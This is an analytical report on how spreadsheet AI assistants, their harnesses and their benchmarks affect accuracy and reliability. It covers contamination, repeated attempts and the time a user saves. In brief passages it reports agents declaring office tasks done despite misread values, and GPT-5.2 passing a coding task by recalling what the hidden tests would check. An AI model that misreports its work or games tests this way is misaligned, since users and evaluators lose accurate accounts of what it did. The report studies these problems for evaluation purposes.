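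### How an agent edits a workbook

Agents usually edit Excel files with openpyxl, which reads and writes formulas but can't calculate them. Danial A., in *How Do LLMs Work With Excel Files?*, describes the first steps and recommends LibreOffice for the calculation. The whole process usually goes like this:

1. A script opens the file with openpyxl and prints the values and formulas, and the model works out the layout from the printout.
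2. The model writes another script, which puts new formulas into cells and saves the file.
3. LibreOffice opens the file in the background, calculates the formulas and stores the results.
4. The model reads the results and corrects anything that looks wrong.
5. The user opens the file in Excel, which calculates by its own rules.

An Excel file stores each formula together with its last result. If the agent skips the third step, cell G2 of the sales grid holds a SUMIFS formula but no total, and the agent can deliver all 48 formulas without seeing any of their results. Reading the results is also risky, because openpyxl loads either the formulas or the stored results, and a script that loads the results and then saves the file replaces every formula with a constant.

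This route is very common. In September 2026, Willison found a 430 MB copy of LibreOffice inside OpenAI's desktop app, along with instructions for the agent on how to use it. According to Grid, Anthropic's published instructions for handling Excel files and Alibaba's agent QwenPaw also rely on LibreOffice.

### What breaks on the way to Excel

Grid describes several files that look fine to the agent but fail when the user opens them.

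| What the file contains | What happens in Excel |
|---|---|
| XLOOKUP without the prefix `_xlfn.` | the cell shows #NAME? |
| LET without the prefix `_xlpm.` on its variable names | Excel reports a problem with the file's content |
| An Excel table with numbers as column headings | Excel reports a problem with the file's content |
| A what-if data table that LibreOffice has saved | Excel reports a problem, and its repair turns the table into fixed numbers |

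Excel can show #NAME? even when the user's version supports the function. Excel displays XLOOKUP in the formula bar but stores `_xlfn.XLOOKUP` in the file, and a model that writes the formula the way people type it leaves out the prefix. Clicking into the cell and pressing Enter usually fixes the error, because Excel then reads the formula as if someone had just typed it.

The problem with headings could easily occur in the sales workbook, because its months are the numbers 1 to 12. If an agent turned the summary grid into an Excel table, Excel would show a repair prompt when someone opened the file. LibreOffice would open the same file without an error, so the agent's check would pass.

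Damage to the what-if table can do the most harm. This table shows how a result, such as a share price, changes under different assumptions. After the repair, its numbers are right for the current inputs but no longer change with new ones. Anthropic has since changed its instructions so that LibreOffice calculates on a copy and only the values go back into the original. The same instructions forbid XLOOKUP, FILTER and four other newer functions on the grounds that LibreOffice can't evaluate them, although it has been able to since 2024. A user may therefore get an older formula because of the harness, even if the model would have chosen a newer one.

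LibreOffice also calculates some formulas differently from Excel. Grid, which sells its own spreadsheet engine, ran more than 100,000 test cases from eight open-source collections through 13 engines. LibreOffice matched Excel on 87.4% of them, while Grid's engine differed from Excel on about one in 800. Grid designed the comparison itself, but it has published the tests so that others can repeat them.

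The 87.4% comes from mostly unusual cases, so it doesn't measure how often LibreOffice gets everyday formulas right. Some of the cases come from LibreOffice's own test collection, which often expects LibreOffice's answer where the two programs differ. A plain SUMIFS almost certainly gives the same total in both. But when a formula depends on an unusual case where the programs differ, the user sees a different number from the one the agent checked.

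### The same model in different harnesses

*SpreadsheetBench 2* measured the effect of the harness by running one model, GLM-5, on 50 tasks in four harnesses. GLM-5 scored 15.45% in the researchers' own harness, 14.20% in the programming agent Claude Code, and 8.66% in each of two other programming agents, Cline and Kilo Code. The researchers built their harness for spreadsheets, with a tool that displays formulas and their results, which may explain part of its lead. But the best and worst harnesses differ by only three or four tasks out of 50, a gap that a second run could easily have narrowed, and the paper gives no error margins.

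The researchers also had people test four commercial products (Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel, GLM in Excel and Kimi Sheet) on 30 hard tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, and none of the four beat the models in the researchers' harness. The testers gave each product only the instruction and the file. This made the comparison fair to the models, but a real user could have answered questions or pointed out mistakes.

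An assistant inside Excel doesn't necessarily do better work, even though it avoids going through LibreOffice. In the workbooks that Yen and colleagues studied, Claude and ChatGPT inside Excel did worse than Claude on the web. The leading models also scored about the same when run in one shared harness, but their scores differed more in their makers' own products. Yen and colleagues conclude that the harness is one of the main factors in spreadsheet performance.

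Programming tests show much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where researchers replaced a harness designed for programming with a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Each model lost 34 points, which is more than the 22 points by which Claude led in both harnesses.

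Model rankings can change as well. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on rules for how banks treat customers. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a reviewer checked the answers (93.6%) and last when the model had to search for the rules (82.1%). The margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither harness was consistently better.

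Averaged over many tests, however, the model matters much more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a formula of this kind to its results:

score = baseline + effect of the model + effect of the harness + difficulty of the benchmark + error

On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, so the range for models was 5.2 times as wide. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters even with the right harness. It is less useful to someone choosing among the top three models, which differ by much less than 0.451. The formula also gives each harness a single effect for all models, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another can appear to make no difference.

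Some of the largest score gaps between harnesses are partly artefacts of how the harness was connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. In the paper's own experiments, no harness led consistently, though one beat another by 14 points over two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The paper recommends comparing any difference between harnesses with the difference between repeated runs of the same set-up.

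For easy tasks, the software around the model may affect the cost more than the result. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools, they scored about two points higher at a third to a half of the cost. Most of the lost points came from misreading values on the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway.

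Grid's runs on the 400 checked forum questions show that a model's name on a leaderboard can be misleading. Grid's median score rose from 85.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 89.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Grid attributes most of the rise to improvements in its own software. When it kept the software fixed and replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose from 90.0% to 91.0%, but a second Opus run scored 90.0%. Grid also claims that an agent with its engine beats one without, but it reports no run of the same model without the engine.

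### How the model sees the sheet

One part of the harness converts the two-dimensional sheet into text. The simplest way is to send the cells row by row. To find the value in row 300, column 3, the model then has to keep track of hundreds of rows and commas, which language models do poorly.

Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, tested a shorter description. It gives each large block of similar cells one entry, with its position, its type of data, its formula if it has one, and the values at its edges. In the sales workbook, the 500 amounts would become a single entry for C2:C501. The 48 formulas can share one entry too, because Cheng writes them in a notation that gives positions relative to the current cell:

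`=SUMIFS(R2C3:R501C3,R2C2:R501C2,RC6,R2C1:R501C1,R1C)`

Here `RC6` means "this row, column 6" and `R1C` means "row 1, this column", so every correct copy of the formula is identical. A number typed over one of the totals would stand out.

Cheng ran GPT-4.1 on each of 50 requests three times with plain text and three times with the short description of the sheet. With plain text, the model failed at least once on 22 requests. With the description, it got all three runs right on 16 of those 22. On the 27 requests where the model needed to see more of the sheet, it also processed 86% less text in total with the description.

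The improvement in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. Cheng selected the 22 cases because plain text had failed in them, and some of those failures were bad luck. If plain text had an 80% chance of success on each run, three new runs would all succeed 51% of the time (0.8³), so about 11 of the 22 cases would reach a perfect score without any change. Cheng gives no matching count for the other 28 cases, where the short description could have introduced new failures. The two versions also ran in different products, both from Cheng's company, so they may have differed in more than the description. The reduction in text is more convincing because it follows directly from sending fewer cells.

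### Why a user's product can differ from the tested model

Researchers often test models at settings that a user may never see. *SpreadsheetBench 2* set GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to high reasoning effort, which lets a model work longer before it answers. Garre and colleagues allowed up to 200 turns and an hour for each attempt. Companies that sell assistants have to consider waiting time and cost. GPT for Work ran Claude Opus 4.7 at medium effort, with an average of 24 seconds and about $0.14 per task, and reports that its rival Tetra averaged 112 seconds. It argues that a fast assistant that sometimes fails can serve users better than a slow one that fails less. This argument favors the company's own product, but it is reasonable when failures are easy to see. It is weaker for silent errors, which take just as long to find after a quick answer.

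Products may also route some requests to a cheaper model. GPT for Work mentions choosing when to fall back to a cheaper option as part of designing a product. A short request for a SUMIFS formula looks easy, so a router might send it to a smaller model, even if the subscription page advertises the largest one.

File access can matter more than either. Garre and colleagues note that loading a workbook into a data frame, Python's usual format for tables, keeps the values but drops colours, comments and drawings. Their harness let models that can process images extract and view pictures from a workbook. The same model could not find an equipment label that appears only in a pasted diagram if a product passed on only the values.

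Even a test of the actual product goes out of date. *MBABench-2.0* recorded the date of every attempt because the Excel add-ins it tested show no version number. A company can change the model, the instructions or the default effort setting without visible sign, so an assistant that passed in May could be different by October.

### When the reference answer is open to dispute

The test marked 370 of GPT for Work's 400 answers to the checked forum questions as right. The company reviewed the other 30 and judged 19 debatable and 11 wrong. One debatable task asked for a percentage as a whole number, such as "67% WIN RATE", but also "with .00 decimal". The assistant wrote 67%, and the reference answer was 66.67%. Another asked it to delete the blank rows above a cell that says "Code" but didn't specify whether a row counts as blank if only its first column is empty. The assistant deleted only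 completely empty rows and explained the alternative. A real user would probably have found that helpful, but the test gave no credit for it.

If all 19 debatable answers counted as right, the score would rise from 92.5% to 97.25%. The vendor had an obvious interest in that result, and it reviewed only its failures, without checking whether any of its passes were lucky. The test's organisers accepted four of the 21 corrections it proposed.

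WPS AI later failed only seven of the 400 tasks, which is a reason to take the other objections less seriously. Unless the organisers changed the reference answers in between, it matched the expected answer in at least 12 of the 19 debatable cases. The expected reading may have been the more natural one in many of them, but Grid warns that a developer who reliably gets such tasks right may have fitted its prompts and tools to the test without improving the assistant in general. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

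Writing unambiguous tasks is hard even for professionals, and forum users asking for help had no independent reviewers to check their questions. Only 225 of the candidate tasks for *SpreadsheetBench 2* passed the first independent review, and the researchers had to repair another 96 before using them.

The choice of grader can also change a score. *SpreadsheetBench 2* uses AI models to judge charts. Claude Opus 4.6's charts met 71.1% of the conditions according to GPT-5.5 but 62.4% according to Qwen3.7-plus. The two judges ranked the eight tested models in nearly the same order, so readers can trust the order more than the percentages.

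### Questions and answers that models may have seen

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. The forum questions are an obvious risk because they come from public sites such as MrExcel and ExcelForum, where replies often contain a working formula. The test itself has been public since 2024, and Grid has also published every transcript and output file from its leaderboard run. This lets others check Grid's score, but it puts another set of mostly correct answers online. Neither Grid nor GPT for Work reports a check for contamination, so its effect on these scores is unknown.

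Contamination can also make ambiguous tasks easier. A model trained on the original thread may pick the kind of blank row the user meant, even though the request doesn't specify it.

The best-documented case is the programming test SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 bugs from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the project's code, and its fix has to pass tests hidden from it. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having experts screen an earlier one for faulty problems. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the set and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

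OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | the tests check three repairs, but the description covers only one |
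| Other | 5.1% | various |

A spreadsheet test would have the first fault if it required the sales totals to use a helper column with a particular name, but the assistant's instructions didn't mention that column.

OpenAI then looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the answers and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5's prompts could have given away the answers, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks and then reviewed them by hand.

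A model can remember a fix without using it, but OpenAI also has an example of a model using one. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1 and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

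OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but it found the first signs in its own model, which makes the account more credible. It doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, though later results suggest that the effect could be large. About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are faulty, and OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. If the top score of 97% that *Beyond Passing Tests* gives for September 2026 covers all 500 problems in their original form, the leading model failed only 15 and so passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Models had surely become better programmers by then, and a good one can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions, but skill alone probably doesn't explain so many passes.

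Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also reports making major improvements to its harness in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may come from the improved harness, a better model or a remembered answer.

### Keeping the questions secret

OpenAI recommends that researchers write new tests privately, which is expensive but keeps the answers out of training data. Garre and colleagues did this for *GDP.xlsx*, publishing three of their 70 tasks and keeping the rest secret. Each public task contains a unique string of characters that developers can search for to remove the test from their training data, but this works only if they choose to do it.

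Keeping tasks secret makes a test harder to check. Anyone can download the harness and rerun the three public tasks, but outsiders can't see whether the other 67 contain contradictory requests or wrong reference answers. GPT for Work could dispute 19 of its failures only because it could see the expected cells. Garre and colleagues put every task through three rounds of review, which should have caught many faults, but expert review of SWE-bench Verified still missed some.

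The 67 tasks are also not completely secret. To test a model, the researchers must send the request and parts of the workbook to the company that runs it, and the AI judge's provider also receives the criteria. The tasks therefore stay out of future training data only as long as those companies don't train on what they receive.

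## Will the same request get the same answer twice?

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each task. Someone who needs a similar formula every week also needs to know whether an assistant that got it right once will keep getting it right.

Two right answers seldom match word for word. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. Small differences in what the agents typed into those tools had no clear link to failure, but differences in which tools they used did. When a model followed nearly the same sequence of tools every time, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% otherwise. In the sales grid, a SUMIFS and a SUMPRODUCT formula can give the same 48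 totals, so a useful measure of repeatability has to count right results and ignore the wording.

### Counting repeated attempts

Alongside pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed, researchers use two other measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an assistant makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

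pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The first gives the share of groups with at least one success.

Take the assistant that got the G2 formula right in 16 of 20 fresh chats.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
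| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 28.2% |

The 100% arises because only four of the 20 attempts failed, so any group of five drawn from them must include a success. Five new attempts could still all fail. A simple way to estimate pass^5 is to raise the success rate to the fifth power, which here gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this method gives too high a result on average, because it can count the same successful attempt more than once in a group.

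pass@k measures capability, and it suits people who can recognise a right answer when they see one. A programmer with automatic tests can ask for five scripts and keep one that passes. A spreadsheet user with five believable versions of the sales grid has no such test, so pass^k is closer to what they need.

### Two assistants that both score 90%

Suppose assistant A always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten. Assistant B solves every task 90% of the time, with each attempt independent of the last.

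| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks with mixed results in five attempts | 0 | about 41 |

A leaderboard based on single attempts would rank A and B equal. B would win on pass@5, and A would win by 31 points on pass^5. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the measures have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the overall 90% to the fifth power would give 59% for both assistants and hide the difference.

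A user can learn A's limits. If the ten failures all involve lookups that match two columns, the user will notice after a few of them and write those formulas by hand. The user learns nothing from B's failures, because the same request would probably have worked a minute later and any other request could fail next. Finding B's ten wrong answers means checking all 100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes the same argument about agents in general, that developers can debug a fixed set of failures and put safeguards around it. Users and developers can only benefit in this way if the failures share a recognisable pattern or the same tasks keep coming back.

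B's one advantage is that its errors are easier to catch. If the user asks B twice in separate chats and the first total is wrong, the second will be right nine times out of ten, and comparing the two will reveal the error. A fails both times and may well give the same wrong total, so asking it again is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

Real assistants are somewhere between the two. If an assistant's pass@1 is 90%, its pass^5 must be between 59% and 90%, and where that score falls in the range shows which of the two the assistant resembles more.

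### Spreadsheet tasks that flip between pass and fail

Grid tested this on 100 of the checked forum questions, chosen to match the spread of difficulty in the full set of 400. It ran the same agent five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed nothing between runs. Twelve of the 100 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. In an earlier group of four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 tasks had mixed results.

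At most 88 of the tasks could have passed all five times, so pass^5 was no higher than 88% on this sample. Still, 12 is much closer to assistant A's zero than to the 41 expected from assistant B. Most of the tasks had the same result every time.

The flips are surprising because Grid had set the temperature to 0. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. The temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely one. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and Grid also set top_k to 1, which removes every other candidate. In theory, the same input should then produce the same output.

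In practice the probabilities themselves shift slightly between runs. Computers round decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift determines which one the model picks. In a single reply this may change one word. An agent, however, reads each step's result before taking the next, so an early difference can lead it to use a different range or formula. Grid found that its single-reply tests were fairly stable at temperature 0, while agent runs of more than 20 steps were not.

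People who use an assistant through a chat window normally can't set the temperature. Yagubyan used 1.0, the default at most providers, so everyday replies probably vary more than Grid's did.

Grid's longer series ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 questions seven times. The agent typically failed 35 to 45 questions per run, but there were only 14 it failed every time. So roughly a third of the failures in any one run were tasks the agent never solved, and it solved the rest in at least one other run. Grid may have adjusted its software between some of these runs, so some of the variation may not be due to chance. Grid also doesn't report how many tasks passed all seven times, which would be more useful to a user than knowing that 386 passed at least once.

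An early mistake by Grid shows how easily this kind of luck can look like progress. The company reran only the tasks that had failed that day, and the score rose from about 82% to 85.7%. A full rerun erased the gain. Rerunning only the failures can't lower a score, because it doesn't retest the tasks that passed by luck.

### How far chance can move a score

A score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. For a score of 90% on 400 tasks, the standard error is

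√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. A different set of 400 similar tasks could easily give 88% or 92%.

Milletarì and Kundu separate this uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the score = (differences between tasks + run-to-run noise / attempts per task) / number of tasks

One run on 400 tasks gives both A and B a standard error of 1.5 points. A's uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of tasks, so running the test ten times doesn't reduce it. B's comes entirely from variation between runs, so ten runs reduce it to about 0.5 points. Counting repeated attempts as new tasks makes a score look far too precise. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

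Grid's 12 flips give a rough estimate of the noise in a real spreadsheet agent's score. If all 12 tasks passed half the time, which adds the most noise, and the full set behaved like the sample, rerunning the 400 questions would typically move the score by about 0.9 points. Grid describes "several points of noise", which seems high for a full run, since six of its seven Claude Sonnet 5 runs landed between 90% and 91.25%. Its advice still holds. Two equally good products would often differ by a point after one run each, so a lead of one or two points on this test is weak evidence that one is better.

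### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first published in February 2026 and later extended, examines whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used the benchmarks GAIA, which has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

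Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The researchers then reworded each request in five ways, made some tools fail, and changed details such as date formats. They calculated twelve measures, in four groups, from the results.

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same |
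| Robustness | how much accuracy survives rewording, failing tools and changed formats |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are |

To measure consistency of outcome, they take the share p of successful attempts at each task, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task the assistant always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0. In the long run, assistant A would score 1 and assistant B 0.64.

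Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

The overall score doesn't fit a spreadsheet user's needs very well. A third of its consistency part depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and another third on whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that fills in the right 48 totals using different steps each time would lose points for something the user never sees. But outcome consistency was also poor, so the finding doesn't depend only on those two measures.

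The results on predictability matter more to someone deciding what to check. Recent models are better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are no better at picking out their wrong answers, and some of the newest are worse. An assistant that reports 90% confidence in every formula and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the wrong ones.

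Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two equally accurate agents can behave differently, one like A and the other like B. Greater capability would remove this need if a model never failed, but according to the paper, current agents are far from that point.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Later models come much closer to that point on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them released since the summer, on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

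The models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which is 16 right answers in a row. The table shows results for five of the models. The last column covers only the families on arithmetic, sorting, editing text and following exact instructions, which are the most like formula work.

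| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, one question | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4, maths and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on family pass^4. Small differences between models also grow when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.

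Much of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from consistent errors rather than erratic behaviour. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. A family also fails if the model gets any one of its four questions wrong, so one consistent weakness is enough to fail the whole family.

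These figures don't measure how often assistants fail at everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. People working alone without a calculator got 90.8% of the original questions right. Someone with that success rate and independent errors, trying each question once, would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question, so the human score on family pass^4 is unknown.

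The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the maths and symbols families, but by only three points on vision questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score over all families fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Gemini 4 Neon's scores hardly changed. A user whose product runs at a low setting without their knowledge could therefore see far more variation than they would expect from the top line of a leaderboard.

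### The same request in other words

Users rarely repeat a request exactly. One person asks for "total sales by region and month", while a colleague who wants the same formula asks to "add up column C for each region in F and each month in row 1".

In the Princeton study, the models differed more clearly in their sensitivity to wording than in their handling of technical faults. Most coped well when a tool failed or a date format changed. When the researchers reworded requests, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench's airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA's research questions. The paper's explanation is that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whatever the wording, while a slightly different reading of a research question can start a completely different search. A request for one formula in a described sheet is probably closer to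 the airline case, and "tidy up this workbook" is probably closer to the research case.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), an older and much smaller test, found a similar effect when it changed the requests for 20 tasks by using synonyms, reordering conditions, adding irrelevant details and making corrections partway through. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of those changes also make a request harder, and the model is long out of date.

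The families in *Humanity's First Exam* give more recent evidence. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually confined to one of its four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the rest. So an assistant can write the right formula for one sheet and fail on a nearly identical one, perhaps because of a detail that no user would think important.

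Vague requests add to the variation. Yagubyan scored how closely the details of an agent's actions matched from run to run, where 1 means identical. Clear requests averaged 0.72, while deliberately vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", averaged 0.52. The choice of model had no statistically clear effect on this score. The size of the difference between clear and vague requests is uncertain because the study used only four vague tasks and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.

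### Requests spread over several messages

People also tend to explain what they want bit by bit. A user might ask for a formula that totals sales by region, then mention that the totals should be monthly, and only then that the data start in row 5.

Laban and colleagues compared complete requests with the same requests split over several messages. Performance fell by about 30% when the models received the details in pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this experiment and reports the same effect in later models, including GPT-5.2. Laban and colleagues attribute the drop to models guessing the missing details early on and then sticking to those guesses. In the sales example, a model would assume that the data start in row 2 and might keep that range after the user has corrected it.

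Liu and colleagues blame the exchange between user and model, since the model can do the task when it has all the details. The simulated users in these experiments never object to a wrong guess. Real users sometimes do, so their results probably suffer less than the experiments suggest. But users can only object to a wrong guess if they notice it, and a range that begins in the wrong row is easy to miss.

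More recent studies mostly confirm that the problem exists, but they differ widely on its size. *ToolTurns* (2026) found that models scored 2 to 16 points lower on a second follow-up request than on the opening one. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. The AI judge couldn't see the evidence from earlier steps, so some of the drop may come from the grading. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before they answer. Most became less accurate and less reliable when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small open models to handle split requests, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their performance on complete ones.

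*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found a related error, in which models keep applying requirements the user has withdrawn. If a user first asks to exclude refunds and later decides to include them, the formula may still exclude them, making the totals slightly too high.

In Liu and colleagues' paper, a second model recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant saw it. A user can do the same by hand. After three or four corrections, opening a new chat and stating the whole request once is often better than correcting the formula again.

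### Stronger models vary less

The Princeton finding that reliability has barely improved is hard to reconcile with some later results. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the cause of each of 90 recorded breakdowns of online services. They ran two OpenAI models, the small GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, three times each.

With GPT-6 Luna, 32% to 36% of the cases had mixed results, compared with 7% to 8% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The share of cases that the agents solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the stronger model's advantage was mostly that it solved the same cases every time. Single runs of the weaker model were nearly useless for comparing products. For example, OpenAI's Codex solved 62% of the cases in one run with GPT-6 Luna and 76% in another, while its three runs with GPT-6.1 Sol were within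 about one point of each other.

Two models from one company are limited evidence, but the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* show the same pattern. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on a single question was 24.5 points for GPT-6 Luna, 6.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gaps differ partly because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 was 97.8%, so its pass^4 couldn't be lower than 91.5%. But its pass^4 was 97.5%, near the top of the possible range, so almost all of its few failures were on questions it got wrong all four times.

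The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The Princeton study used longer tasks and older models, and its score includes steps and costs as well as outcomes. The newer evidence is the better guide for short, well-defined questions, such as most formula requests.

Training can also make a model more reliable without making it more capable. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success rate on single attempts rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. With five attempts per task, the difference was no longer statistically clear, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training mainly taught the model to succeed more often at tasks it could already do. Of 104 banking tasks, 69 had a higher success rate afterwards, but 28 had a lower one. Some of those 28 declines are surely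 due to chance, but an upgrade that raises the average can still break a request that used to work.

Asking the same question twice becomes a weaker check as models become more like assistant A. Asking twice often exposes GPT-6 Luna's mistakes because the two answers differ. When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again, and a user who takes the second answer as confirmation will be more confident in a wrong total.

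## When does an assistant save time on a routine task?

An assistant can write a formula in seconds, but the user also has to describe the sheet, check the reply and put right whatever is wrong with it. The average time for one formula is roughly

time = a + c + p × d × r + p × (1 − d) × L

where a is the time to ask, c the time to check and p the chance that the formula is wrong. The check catches a share d of the wrong formulas, and each of those costs r, the time to redo it. Each one that slips through costs L, the time somebody loses later because of the wrong result.

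Suppose a formula takes 10 minutes to write by hand, 1 minute to request from an assistant and 3 minutes to check, and the assistant is right 90% of the time. If the check catches every error and the user then writes the formula by hand, the average is 1 + 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 minutes, half the time it takes without the assistant. A user who skips the check and loses 200 minutes to every error averages 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 21 minutes, about twice as long as writing the formula by hand.

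Both figures are too optimistic, because checks miss some errors and people who write their own formulas get some of them wrong. The table uses Panko's averages, in which inspection catches about 60% of errors and people make errors in 3.9% of cells.

| Way of working | If a missed error costs 20 minutes | If it costs 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, wrong 3.9% of the time | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| Assistant, no check | 3.0 | 21.0 |
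| Assistant, check catches 60% of errors | 5.4 | 12.6 |
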